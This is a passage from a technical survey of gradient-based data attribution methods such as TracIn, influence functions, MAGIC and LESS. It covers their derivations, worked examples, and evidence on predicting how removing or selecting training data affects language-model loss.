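where $\eta$ includes the factor $1/b$. (Their own formula has a minus sign because they define $U$ as the change in loss.) Adding $x$ to any subset increases $U$ by $\eta\, g_x \cdot g_z$, whatever else the subset contains. The increases are all equal, which is why their average, the Shapley value, is the gradient-alignment score. Adding it up over the steps that used $x$ gives first-order TracIn.

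This is one justification for how TracIn divides the effect of a minibatch among its examples. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions, including that examples with identical effects get equal shares and that the shares add up to the total. But the division is fair only within each step, because In-Run Data Shapley, like TracIn, leaves out knock-on effects on later steps.

Including the curvature term makes the value for one step

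$$\eta\, g_x \cdot g_z \;-\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_x^\top H_z \sum_{j \in B_t} g_j .$$

The sum runs over the whole minibatch, including $x$. Near copies of $x$ have gradients that point the same way, so when the curvature in that direction is positive, the amount subtracted grows with each copy. In the worked example, two copies of $x$ scored 0.16 each, but eight copies would score 0.04 each. With ten copies, the step would overshoot so far that each would score zero.

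The term compares only examples in the same minibatch. Wang and colleagues used minibatches of 16 when they trained GPT-2, so two near copies in a large data set would rarely be in the same one. If the copies come at different steps, the later one may get less credit because the model has already learned from the earlier one, but the formula does not directly penalize duplication.

### Filtering a large text collection

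Wang and colleagues used the method to clean part of the Pile, a large, already curated collection of text, with copyrighted material removed. They trained GPT-2 on a random subset of about 10 billion tokens and scored the data against the Pile's validation set. They computed the scores during training without building a separate gradient for each example. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order values, meaning they raised the validation loss on balance.

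They then removed the texts with negative values and trained again. The new model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer iterations, whether they had filtered with first-order or second-order values. Filtering with influence functions also helped, but slightly less. The 25% figure leaves out the earlier training run that produced the scores, so filtering mainly helps people who will reuse the filtered data. Some of the removed texts were low in quality, but others may have come from subjects that the validation set covered poorly.

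The value of a text also changed during training. For a validation text about mathematics, ordinary web pages helped during the first few iterations, then became harmful, and finally had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that such pages teach a new model basic grammar and common knowledge, which it soon no longer needs to learn. A score computed at the final checkpoint would not include that early contribution.

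### Adjusting the score for Adam

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, but scored the data as if each update were a multiple of the gradient. Adam's two running averages are

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,\big(g_t - m_{t-1}\big) \quad \text{and} \quad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,\big(g_t^2 - v_{t-1}\big).$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the minibatch, and squaring applies to each entry separately. Adam corrects both averages for their low values early in training, which a hat indicates, and then makes the update

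$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon},$$

where the tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Wang and colleagues set $\beta_1$ to 0.9, so only a tenth of $m_t$ came from the current minibatch. The rest was momentum from earlier ones. The denominator gives more weight to parameters whose gradients are usually small. It also depends on the current gradient, so the effects of the examples in a minibatch no longer simply add up.

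Ding and colleagues make the effects add up again by treating the averages from before the step as fixed. They approximate the denominator by $A = \sqrt{\hat v_{t-1}} + \epsilon$ and drop higher powers of the current gradient. With a positive sign for helpful examples, their score for one step is

$$\eta\, g_z \cdot \frac{c_1 m_{t-1}}{A} \;+\; \eta\, g_z \cdot \frac{c_2\, g_x}{A},$$

where the division is entry by entry and $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend only on $\beta_1$ and the step number. The second term is the gradient-alignment score with a preconditioner: each parameter's contribution is divided by the typical size of its gradient. The first term comes from momentum and is the same for every example in the minibatch. It is odd to credit this to $x$, because the momentum would have moved the model without $x$ too. It cannot change the ranking within a step, but it can affect comparisons between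 examples used at different steps.

The correlation of more than 0.99 that Ding and colleagues report is for their score before they approximate its denominator. In the same run, the plain score reached 0.84. The approximate score had a correlation of 0.98 with the full one, but this fell to 0.75 during the first ten steps, when Adam has little gradient history. Their figure of 0.11 for the plain score seems to come from comparing separate runs with Adam and plain gradient descent, so it reflects differences between the runs as well as between the formulas.

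The practical results are less clear. Ding and colleagues had a language model paraphrase a training text, used the paraphrase as the validation example, and checked how high the original ranked among about 1,000 texts. The average rank was about 7 with the Adam version and 150 with the plain score. Keyword matching did better than both, with an average rank of 1.4, and fell behind the Adam version only when the wording changed substantially. In a similar earlier test by Wang and colleagues on their GPT-2 model, the plain score ranked the original first among about 320,000 texts. The plain score may therefore have done poorly in the newer test partly because of the smaller model or other details of the set-up.

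Ding and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring examples from a set of 5,000 sentences labelled for sentiment and retrained a small language model on the rest with AdamW. Accuracy was 88.8% after they removed 10% of the examples this way, compared with 87.0% after they removed 10% at random. When they removed 20%, the advantage shrank to 0.35 percentage points, or about three of the 872 validation sentences. They tested the plain score only on models trained without Adam, so the experiment does not show whether the Adam version of the score chooses better data for the same model.

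Deng and colleagues provide more direct evidence, although their method also follows each effect through later steps. On the same AdamW-trained models, they compared a version of it that models AdamW with one that assumes plain gradient steps. The AdamW version was better for all twelve combinations of model and learning rate. For GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate, its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.84, compared with 0.48 for the plain version.

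An earlier method for choosing fine-tuning data, LESS, also builds Adam's rescaling into the score. *OptiSelect* (2026) reports that LESS consistently chose better data for Adam-trained models than a version based on plain gradients. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for data attribution, describes LESS as TracIn with the training gradients converted to Adam updates and cosine similarity in place of the dot product. Only the training gradient needs converting, because the validation gradient is the slope of the loss on $z$, which does not depend on which optimiser makes the step.

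## How well the scores predict the effect of removing data

TracIn, Grad-Dot and leave-one-out retraining answer different questions about the same pair of examples:

| Question | Direct measurement | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| What did $x$ do for $z$ at the steps that used it? | Compare the loss on $z$ before and after each of those steps | TracIn |
| What would one more step on $x$ do now? | Take the step and measure the loss again | Grad-Dot |
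| What would the final model be like without $x$? | Retrain without $x$ | Influence functions, or methods that follow the effect of $x$ through later steps |

People often want to know what removing $x$ from the training data would do. That depends on everything the model learned after training on $x$, which may have reinforced the effect of $x$ or erased it. The gradient dot product approximates how a single training step on $x$ changes the validation loss. This change and the effect of removing $x$ can rank a training pool differently, even when both are calculated exactly.

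### How later steps alter the effect

The simplest way to remove $x$ is to take it out of a single step $s$ and repeat every later step with the same minibatches. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting change in the final loss on $z$ the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect.

Let $\delta_t$ be the gap between the two runs' parameters just before step $t$, that is, the parameters without $x$ minus those with it. Leaving out $x$ opens a gap of

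$$\delta_{s+1} = \eta_s\, \nabla \ell(\theta_s, x),$$

where $\eta_s$ again includes the factor $1/b$. At each later step, both runs train on the same minibatch but start from slightly different parameters. Their gradients therefore differ by about $H_t\, \delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of that minibatch's loss, and the gap becomes

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx \delta_t - \eta_t H_t\, \delta_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, \delta_t .$$

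Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Repeating this up to the last step and multiplying by the final gradient of $z$ gives the estimated rise in the loss:

$$\eta_s\, \nabla \ell(\theta_T, z)^\top \big[(I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{s+1} H_{s+1})\big]\, \nabla \ell(\theta_s, x).$$

TracIn's term for the same step leaves out all the matrices and takes the gradient of $z$ at step $s$ instead of at the end of training.

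Along a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, each later step multiplies the gap by $1 - \eta h$. If $\eta h$ is 0.01, about 37% of the gap remains after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. The gap persists in flat directions and grows in directions of negative curvature.

The three-step run from the previous section, which trained on $x$, then $x'$, then $x$ again, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose we leave $x$ out of the first step only. The first parameter, the only one that affects the loss on $z$, then differs by 0.2 from its value in the original run. The step on $x'$ widens this gap to 0.22, and the second step on $x$ narrows it to 0.122. The loss on $z$ ends 0.077 higher than in the original run, where the first step lowered it by 0.180. The formula above predicts a rise of 0.069, while TracIn's term for the first step is 0.200.

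However, accounting for later steps does not always improve the prediction. Leaving $x$ out of the third step alone raises the final loss by 0.070, but leaving it out of both steps that use it raises the loss by 0.244, because no other step on $x$ then makes up for the missing one. Adding the formula's predictions for the two steps gives only 0.133, while TracIn's total of 0.276 is much closer. The learning rate in this example is so large that each step on $x$ halves the error on $x$. With smaller steps, the two removals would affect each other less.

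Wang and colleagues also show which later examples weaken the effect of $x$. They approximate each Hessian by adding up $g_y\, g_y^\top$ over the examples $y$ in the minibatch. A later step on $y$ then changes the contribution of $x$ from $g_x$ to

$$g_x - \eta\, (g_y \cdot g_x)\, g_y .$$

A later training example $y$ reduces an earlier example's influence more when the dot product of their gradients is larger. For example, an early text about quantum computing has little influence on the final model if many similar texts follow, but keeps its influence if few do.

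Their method works backwards from the last step and stores the result for each training example as a vector called a data value embedding. The score is the dot product of this vector with the final gradient of any $z$. The derivation assumes plain gradient steps. Deng and colleagues' AdamW-influence extends it to AdamW by tracking the gap in both of Adam's running averages as well as in the parameters.

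MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, replays the training run and differentiates the final loss on $z$ backwards through every update. This gives the exact rate at which the loss changes as the weight of $x$ changes slightly. Removing $x$ completely can still change the loss by a different amount than this rate predicts.

### Influence functions and the dot product

Influence functions ignore the order of training. They assume that the parameters have reached a minimum of the average training loss, and estimate how far that minimum would move if $x$ had a little less weight. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, set out the calculation in two steps. Adding $\epsilon\, \ell(\theta, x)$ to the average training loss moves the minimum by about $-\epsilon\, H^{-1} g_x$, where $H$ is the Hessian of that average loss. Multiplying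 this movement by $g_z$ gives the change in the loss on $z$. Removing one of $N$ examples corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$, so

$$\text{LOO}(x, z) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, g_z^\top H^{-1} g_x .$$

Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix leaves $g_z \cdot g_x / N$, which ranks the training pool exactly as Grad-Dot does.

Wei and colleagues derive both scores from one calculation. They approximate further training by minimising a Taylor expansion of the training loss plus a penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the squared distance from the current parameters. If the expansion includes only the gradient, the score is $g_z \cdot g_x / \lambda$. If it also includes the curvature, the score is $g_z \cdot (H + \lambda I)^{-1} g_x$, where $H$ is now the Hessian of the summed training loss. When $\lambda$ is very large, the penalty outweighs the curvature and the ranking is again the same as the dot product's.

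The influence function also follows from the matrix products above. Suppose that training uses the whole data set at every step, that $x$ has slightly less weight for $K$ steps, and that the Hessian stays constant. The gaps opened at the different steps then add up to a multiple of

$$\eta\, \big[I + (I - \eta H) + \dots + (I - \eta H)^{K-1}\big]\, g_x = \big[I - (I - \eta H)^K\big]\, H^{-1} g_x .$$

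For $K = 1$, this is $\eta\, g_x$, the update behind the gradient-alignment score. If the curvature is positive in every direction and the learning rate is small enough, $(I - \eta H)^K$ shrinks towards zero as $K$ grows, so the expression approaches $H^{-1} g_x$. The dot product therefore describes the immediate effect of reweighting $x$, while the influence function describes the effect after training has converged again.

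The influence function and the dot product can rank training examples very differently. The influence function gives a direction with curvature 0.01 a hundred times as much weight as one with curvature 1, while the dot product weights both equally. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with a regularised logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They chose this model because its training loss has a single minimum, so they could calculate the relevant quantities accurately.

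One study used a simple model to compare the exact effects of one training step with the inverse-Hessian estimate of the effects once training settles at a new minimum. The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated, and following the effects for five steps instead of one hardly changed the first ranking. So in this model, a dot product could predict the effect of a step perfectly and still be almost useless for predicting the effect of retraining.

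Ranking training examples by their effect on the model's raw score for a class on $z$, instead of on the loss, also gave significantly different results. Li and colleagues argue that researchers often blame approximation error when methods actually disagree because they measure different quantities. They also found approximation error, which grew with the size of the step.

Methods that include the Hessian can also fail. Ye and colleagues trained an image classifier on a version of CIFAR-10 with many wrong labels and tried to find those labels by estimating each training image's effect on a clean validation set. TracIn and influence functions both became ineffective once the model had fitted the noisy data. Ye and colleagues attributed this to sharp curvature in the validation loss. When the curvature is sharp, a first-order estimate of the change in loss can be badly wrong even if the method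 predicts the change in parameters perfectly.

### Tests that continue training

Wei and colleagues also tested influence functions in their further-training experiments, in which Grad-Dot did well at first and then got worse. For each data set, they left out 50 or 100 training examples, one at a time.

As training went on, influence functions' match with the measured effects held steady or improved, unlike Grad-Dot's, but it was never as close as that of the first-order methods at their best. This fits the split between immediate and long-run effects, although influence functions, like Grad-Dot, did poorly on the images and the sentences. But DataInf, an approximation of the influence function that takes less compute, produced nearly the same scores as Grad-Dot, with a cosine between the two typically above 0.95.

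Averaging the measured effects over more random orderings of the data improved their match with the scores, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 orderings. Gradient scores therefore seem better at predicting an average effect than the effect in a single run. But these tests measure how much a finished model still depends on $x$, which may differ from what $x$ originally contributed.

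### Tests that repeat the training run

To measure what $x$ contributed, researchers have to retrain without it. Wang and colleagues did this with a small network trained on MNIST digits for three epochs, using plain gradient steps and the same minibatches each time. Data value embeddings ranked the examples much as retraining did, both when an example was removed from only the last epoch and when it was removed from all three. Influence function scores correlated only very weakly with the retraining results. They were also the same for an example in both cases, because influence functions use only the final model.

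The effect of removing data is harder to trace through later training steps when the run is longer. Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three epochs on either 512 or 1,024 sequences of 256 tokens. At a learning rate of 0.0001, doubling the data lowered AdamW-influence's rank correlation with the measured effects from 0.672 to 0.327. At 0.00001, the correlation fell only from 0.810 to 0.785.

The creators of *dattri-LLM* ran a similar test on larger models. They trained each model on 512 sequences of 128 tokens from Wikipedia articles, then removed 50 of the sequences in turn and repeated the run each time. For each of 64 validation sequences, they calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects, and averaged the results:

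| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 | out of memory | out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, sampled gradient entries | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | out of memory | out of memory |
| EK-FAC, full size | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |

This test did not include the plain dot product, and the high correlations of AdamW-influence and MAGIC are not evidence for it, because both methods follow each example's effect through the later training steps. EK-FAC approximates the influence function in a way that makes the Hessian easier to invert. The conditions also favoured methods that follow the training run, because training took only 16 updates, with a peak learning rate of 0.00001, so errors had little chance to build up.

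Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on much longer training runs. They trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on equal parts web text and artificial arithmetic. The training problems required multiplying and then adding, and the test problems required the reverse order. To check the scores, they removed sets of text blocks, retrained from the same checkpoint, and correlated the predicted changes in loss with the actual changes.

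Over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps, the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which multiplies it by more than $10^{50}$ in total. About 45% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. Limiting the gradient's size during the backward pass removed the overflow, but the scores' correlations with the retraining results were only 0.217 and 0.168 for two random seeds. With just 12 retrained models per seed, neither correlation differs clearly from chance.

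MAGIC worked much better over short stretches. For the larger model, Lee and colleagues chose four stretches of 100 steps, starting before, during and after the model learned to solve the test problems. They retrained with 48 different sets of blocks removed from each stretch. The median correlation was at least 0.86 in all four and at least 0.99 in three. In the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 when they extended the stretch to 400 steps, although the longer stretch also used smaller minibatches.

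They also scored the same sets of blocks with a gradient dot product at a single checkpoint, and these scores had close to zero correlation with the results of retraining. This is strong evidence against using the plain score to predict the effect of removal, even over short periods. Because MAGIC accounts for both later steps and the optimiser's rescaling, the comparison does not show how much of the plain score's failure comes from ignoring each.

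Even MAGIC's accurate rankings applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, minibatch size or optimiser, the new rankings of the same blocks had correlations of −0.01 to 0.09 with the old ones. The types of text that mattered were more consistent. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the training data. However, they were equally overrepresented among the most harmful 5%.

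Deleting whole categories gave a clearer result. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the same amount of text was deleted at random. However, the worked examples had the same layout as the test problems, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to write its answers.

### Form and subject

Layout may explain much of what gradient scores detect. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated an answer's form from its subject by rewriting five collections of questions in seven answer formats. The collections covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and computer code. Two formats asked for a true-or-false or yes-or-no judgement, four offered a choice of labelled options, and one required an answer in JSON, a standard way of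 writing structured data.

This produced 35 data sets. Kim and colleagues calculated the gradient of the loss on the answer for 64 examples from each. They then calculated the average cosine between the gradients of each pair of data sets. They left out the parameters that represent individual words, so that shared vocabulary could not explain the results. They also corrected for the variation among gradients within a data set, which pulls the average cosine towards zero.

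Data sets with the same answer format but different subjects had corrected cosines of around 0.4, while those with the same questions but different types of format had cosines close to zero. A four-option mathematics question thus resembled a four-option science question more than it resembled its own true-or-false version. The pattern held for models from several families, with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, and from early in pretraining to the finished chat models.

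Kim and colleagues then looked at which examples LESS chose for three well-known tests when it selected the top 5% of a pool of 270,000. The pool contained nothing from the tests themselves. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test, examples with a single letter as the answer were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. Step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common in the selection for BBH, a set of reasoning problems, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the selection for TydiQA, which tests question answering.

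These results don't show that the scores mispredict the loss. If the right answer is just "B", learning to reply with a single letter can lower the loss whatever the question is about, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that two examples need the same knowledge or reasoning. The experiment is limited to five collections, all in English, and JSON is the only structured output format it tests.

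### Choosing data without predicting removal

People who use gradient scores to select data can reply that they need the selected data to improve the model, which doesn't require predicting the effect of removing one example. A ranking can select useful data even if it gets many individual examples wrong. Format need not be a problem either, since Kim and colleagues accept that training on data in the right format often raises test scores.

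*dattri-LLM* tested Grad-Dot by fine-tuning Llama 3.2-1B on general instructions, although the aim was to improve its summaries of conversations. At every step, Grad-Dot compared the gradients of the eight examples in the minibatch with the gradient of one sample summary, and the four examples with the lowest scores were dropped. The measure of success was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for which lower is better.

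Training on all the examples gave a final perplexity of 6.31. Dropping the lowest-scoring half lowered it, to 5.11 in the best version, which ranked the examples separately for each layer. With LoRA, the best result was 4.87. But perplexity on the summaries drifted upwards when the model trained on all the instructions, so training on less of this unsuitable data may have helped regardless of which examples were dropped. No run dropped a random half for comparison.

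Selecting data during training has an advantage over selecting it in advance, because the scores need only be accurate for a few steps. Deng and colleagues tested this by scoring each candidate for its effect on the validation loss $K$ steps later. On MNIST, the best value of $K$ was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. A larger $K$ includes more of an example's real effect but adds more error. Selecting during training with a small $K$ did at least as well as scoring a completed run and retraining on the selected data.

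Selecting data throughout training may not be necessary. Wang and colleagues used data value embeddings to study the language model Pythia-410M as it trained on part of the Pile. Examples from the very beginning of training had a large influence on the final model, those from the long stretch that followed had little, and influence rose again towards the end. Choosing minibatches by their gradient similarity to validation data only in the early and late periods worked almost as well as doing so at every step.

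The evidence for the plain score remains mixed. In eight comparisons on Llama 3.2-1B, Deng and colleagues found that data chosen with TracIn gave worse perplexity than data chosen with AdamW-influence or with a short look-ahead that assumed plain gradient steps. Kim and colleagues cite work in which LESS did no better than random selection from very large pools. They recommend testing gradient methods against baselines that control for answer format, to see whether gradients improve on choosing examples that look like the test.

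## The symmetry between training and validation examples

The order of the two gradients in a dot product makes no difference, so the score has two readings. Write $\theta_z = \theta - \eta\, g_z$ for the parameters after a step on the validation example. To first order,

$$\ell(\theta, z) - \ell(\theta_x, z) \;\approx\; \eta\, g_z \cdot g_x \;=\; \eta\, g_x \cdot g_z \;\approx\; \ell(\theta, x) - \ell(\theta_z, x).$$

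A gradient step on $x$ lowers the loss on $z$ by about as much as a gradient step on $z$ would lower the loss on $x$. Jain and colleagues call this train-validation symmetry and base their data selection method on it. The symmetry doesn't require the two examples to come from the same source or be statistically independent.

The scores are symmetric, but the rankings they produce need not be. A training example with a very long gradient may be the strongest proponent of hundreds of validation examples, but if the roles are swapped, only one of those validation examples can be the strongest proponent of that training example.

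The symmetry extends to a whole validation set. Taking one step on the average validation loss gives $\theta_Z = \theta - \eta\, \bar g$, and for every $x$ in the training pool

$$\ell(\theta, x) - \ell(\theta_Z, x) \;\approx\; \eta\, \bar g \cdot g_x .$$

The right-hand side is the average score of $x$ over the validation set. A single step therefore changes the loss on each training example by roughly that example's score, so we can score a pool of examples with forward passes.

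Grangier and Iter (2021) derived the same relation in *The Trade-offs of Domain Adaptation for Neural Language Models*, while studying contrastive data selection. This method involves fine-tuning a copy of a language model on a small sample of the target text, then keeping the training texts that have a higher probability under the copy than under the original model. If fine-tuning is a single gradient step, a text's log-probability rises by approximately the learning rate times the average dot product between its gradient and those of the sample texts.

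In practice, people fine-tune for many steps. Grangier and Iter think this can make the comparison more reliable but also makes the copy more likely to overfit the small sample. They also point out that the one-step relation, taken literally, implies that training on any text whose probability falls would make the model worse on the target text, which is not what people usually observe. They suggest that scores should account for effects beyond a single update.

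### Two different curvature terms

The two directions agree only to first order. In the worked example, a step on $x$ with a learning rate of 0.1 lowered the loss on $z$ by 0.18, while the first-order estimate was 0.2. In the reverse direction, the step on $z$ also starts from $\theta = (0, 0)$, where the gradient of the loss on $z$ is $(-1, 0)$. It moves the parameters to $(0.1, 0)$, which raises the prediction for $x$ from 0 to 0.1. The target for $x$ is 2, so its loss falls from $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^2 = 2$ to $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.9^2 = 1.805$, a drop of 0.195.

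The next terms of the two Taylor expansions explain the difference:

$$\text{step on } x: \;\; \eta\, g_x \cdot g_z - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_x^\top H_z\, g_x, \qquad \text{step on } z: \;\; \eta\, g_x \cdot g_z - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_z^\top H_x\, g_z .$$

Each curvature term combines the gradient of the example we train on with the Hessian of the example we measure. For a step on $x$, it takes 0.02 off the prediction, as before. For a step on $z$, $g_z^\top H_x\, g_z = 1$, which takes off only 0.005. The gap widens quickly as the learning rate grows:

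| Learning rate | Formula, both directions | True drop on $z$ after a step on $x$ | True drop on $x$ after a step on $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0198 | 0.01995 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.195 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |

For this simple model, the gap between the two true drops is exactly

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\, (a_x \cdot a_z)^2\, \big(\text{error}_x^2 - \text{error}_z^2\big).$$

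Here the error on $x$ is twice the error on $z$, so a step on $x$ moves the prediction for $z$ twice as far as a step on $z$ moves the prediction for $x$. The curvature term is therefore four times as large for the step on $x$. If the two errors were equal in size, a step on either example would change the loss on the other by the same amount at any learning rate.

With a whole validation set, the reversed step is often smaller than the original one. The length of the average gradient $\bar g$ is at most the average length of the individual gradients, and it is much smaller if they point in different directions. We can also make the validation step as small as we like and scale up the results. Jain and colleagues trained on the validation set at a tenth of their ordinary learning rate to keep the approximation accurate.

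But a smaller validation step can estimate the score more accurately while giving a worse estimate of the real effect of training on $x$. In the example, a step on $z$ with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the loss on $x$ by 0.01995. Multiplying by ten gives 0.1995, which is closer to the formula's 0.2 than the larger step's 0.195, but further from the true reduction of 0.18 in the loss on $z$. The curvature of the loss on $z$ reduces the real effect of a step on $x$, and a step of any size on $z$ cannot measure that reduction.

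### The optimiser has to treat both examples alike

The symmetry also requires the optimiser to turn both gradients into updates in the same way. Suppose it multiplies every gradient by the same preconditioner $P$. The predicted drops are then

$$\eta\, g_z^\top P\, g_x \qquad \text{and} \qquad \eta\, g_x^\top P\, g_z ,$$

which are equal for every pair of gradients if $P$ is symmetric, meaning that it equals its own transpose. Any matrix that just rescales each parameter separately is symmetric. So is the inverse Hessian, which is why influence functions also give the same result when $x$ and $z$ swap roles.

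Adam breaks the symmetry because its rescaling depends on the gradient it is rescaling. In the worked example, Adam's first step on $x$ lowers the loss on $z$ by 0.095 at a learning rate of 0.1. Its first step on $z$ moves the parameters to $(0.1, 0)$, because the second entry of $g_z$ is zero, and lowers the loss on $x$ by 0.195. Reducing the learning rate doesn't restore the symmetry, since the drop in the loss on $x$ remains about twice the drop in the loss on $z$.

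Later in training, Adam's denominator depends mostly on past gradients, so it is nearly the same for both examples. Ding and colleagues' approximation, which fixes the denominator before the step, makes the preconditioner the same for both again. Momentum is still a problem when we take one step on the validation set and measure the loss on each training example. It changes those losses by different amounts, depending on how well each example's gradient aligns with those of recent minibatches. Scores measured this way with Adam already running therefore partly reflect similarity to the recent training data. Momentum doesn't affect the ranking when we compare steps on different training examples.

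Some scores are asymmetric by design. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) converts only the training gradient to an Adam update, so swapping the two examples changes the score. The conversion uses running averages from a short warm-up run on 5% of the data.

Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length before the update, has a similar effect. Sundararajan and Krichene (2022), in *Reciprocity in Machine Learning*, point out that clipping and normalisation change the training update but not the gradient of the loss we measure. In the worked example, $g_x$ has length about 4.5 and $g_z$ has length 1. If the optimiser clips gradients to length 1, the predicted effect of $x$ on $z$ falls from 0.2 to about 0.045, while the predicted effect of $z$ on $x$ stays at 0.2.

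Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, keep the symmetry by applying the same corrections to training and validation gradients. Their method, TrackStar, divides each entry of a gradient by its typical size, compresses the result, adjusts it for an estimate of the curvature and scales it to length one. The score is the dot product of two gradients processed this way. They used it to search the 160 billion tokens on which they had trained an eight-billion-parameter model.

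However, dividing both gradients by the typical size of each entry divides each parameter's contribution to the score by that size squared, while a real step with an Adam-like optimiser divides it by the size only once. TrackStar's rescaling is therefore closer to an influence function with a simplified Hessian than to the effect of one step. Still, when Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one step on each top-ranked text, the texts TrackStar ranked highest raised the probability of the target answer more than those ranked highest by the other methods they compared.

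### When training continues after the step

Later training can also break the symmetry. With $A_t = I - \eta_t H_t$, the earlier estimate of how having $x$ in the minibatch at step $s$ affects the final loss on $z$ becomes

$$\eta_s\, \nabla \ell(\theta_T, z)^\top \, A_{T-1} \cdots A_{s+1} \; \nabla \ell(\theta_s, x).$$

Now put $z$ in the minibatch instead and measure the loss on $x$ at the end. Swapping the examples and transposing the whole product gives

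$$\eta_s\, \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)^\top \, A_{s+1} \cdots A_{T-1} \; \nabla \ell(\theta_T, x).$$

The two formulas multiply the matrices in opposite orders, which matters unless the matrices commute, as they do when the Hessian stays constant. The first formula also uses an early gradient of $x$ and a late gradient of $z$, while the second uses a late gradient of $x$ and an early gradient of $z$.

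Adding a step to the worked example shows the second difference. This step follows the step on $x$ or $z$ and trains on $x'$, the third example from the earlier run, which has features $(1, -1)$ and target 1. Compared with a run that trains on $x'$ alone, training on $x$ first lowers the final loss on $z$ by 0.174, and training on $z$ first lowers the final loss on $x$ by 0.225. Immediately after the first step, the drops were 0.18 and 0.195.

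The step on $x'$ alone changes the error on $z$ from −1 to −0.9 and the error on $x$ from −2 to −2.1. The estimate for training on $x$ and validating on $z$ therefore uses the product of −2 and −0.9, while the estimate for the reverse uses the product of −1 and −2.1. The first-order estimates are 0.198 and 0.231. Shrinking the first step would not change their ratio, because both would shrink in proportion. The order of the matrices doesn't affect the estimates here, because there is only one later step and so only one matrix.

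Once a run has several steps, no single number describes the effect of $x$ on $z$. *Simfluence* (2023) gives a case in which each of two training examples halves the loss on a test example. If the loss starts at 100, whichever example comes first lowers it by 50 and the other by 25. A score that adds up fixed contributions cannot represent this.

### What Jain and colleagues prove about long runs

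Jain and colleagues asked when the two directions still agree after many steps. Their analysis starts with a random base set of $m$ examples, on which the model trains by ordinary gradient descent, using the whole set at every step. It compares two scores for an example $x$ outside the base set:

- The ideal score is the improvement in validation loss from adding $x$ to the base set, averaged over all the steps of the run.
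- The reversed score compares two runs on the base set alone, one of which also takes a small step on the validation set after each ordinary step. The score is the difference between the two runs' losses on $x$, again averaged over the run.

Linear approximations of both scores are accurate. For the ideal score, the error is at most a constant divided by $m^2$, while the score is typically around $1/m$, so the relative error shrinks as the base set grows. For the reversed score, the error shrinks with the square of the size of the validation steps. Both results hold if the gradients and Hessians are bounded and change smoothly, the learning rate is small enough, and the training loss curves upwards in every direction throughout the run.

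They then compare the two approximations in two cases. In the first, gradient descent converges to a strict local minimum of the training loss, where the loss rises in every direction. As the run gets longer, both scores, suitably scaled, approach the same limit:

$$\frac{1}{m}\, \bar g^\top H^{-1} g_x ,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss at the minimum and both gradients also come from there. This is the influence function. The two directions agree because the parameters stop moving. Early and late gradients become the same, and all the matrices become equal, so their order no longer matters.

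The second case is a linear model with squared error and more parameters than base examples. Such a model has many directions in parameter space along which its predictions on the base set don't change. Training on the base set does nothing to undo a shift along these free directions, so the effects of repeated steps pile up and both scores grow in proportion to the length of the run. Divided by that length, they both approach a multiple of

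$$r_x \sum_j r_{z_j}\, \big(\psi_{z_j} \cdot P\, \psi_x\big).$$

Here $\psi$ is an example's list of features, $r$ is the error that remains after training on the base set, and $P$ keeps only the part of the features that lies in the free directions. This has the same form as the score in the worked example, two errors times a similarity, but features that the base set has already pinned down no longer count. (The learning-rate limit in the published theorem seems to be upside down. Gradient descent converges on this loss if $\eta$ is below $2/\lVert \Psi \rVert^2$, where $\lVert \Psi \rVert$ is the largest singular value of the matrix of base-set features.)

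Neither case describes a large network well. A model with far more parameters than training examples usually has flat directions, so it has no strict minimum, and Jain and colleagues call the assumption of one unrealistic for fine-tuning. Their accuracy results need upward curvature, which is open to the same objection. The theorems also apply to full-batch training in the limit of infinitely many steps, whereas the experiments used minibatches of 16 and trained on the base set for four epochs.

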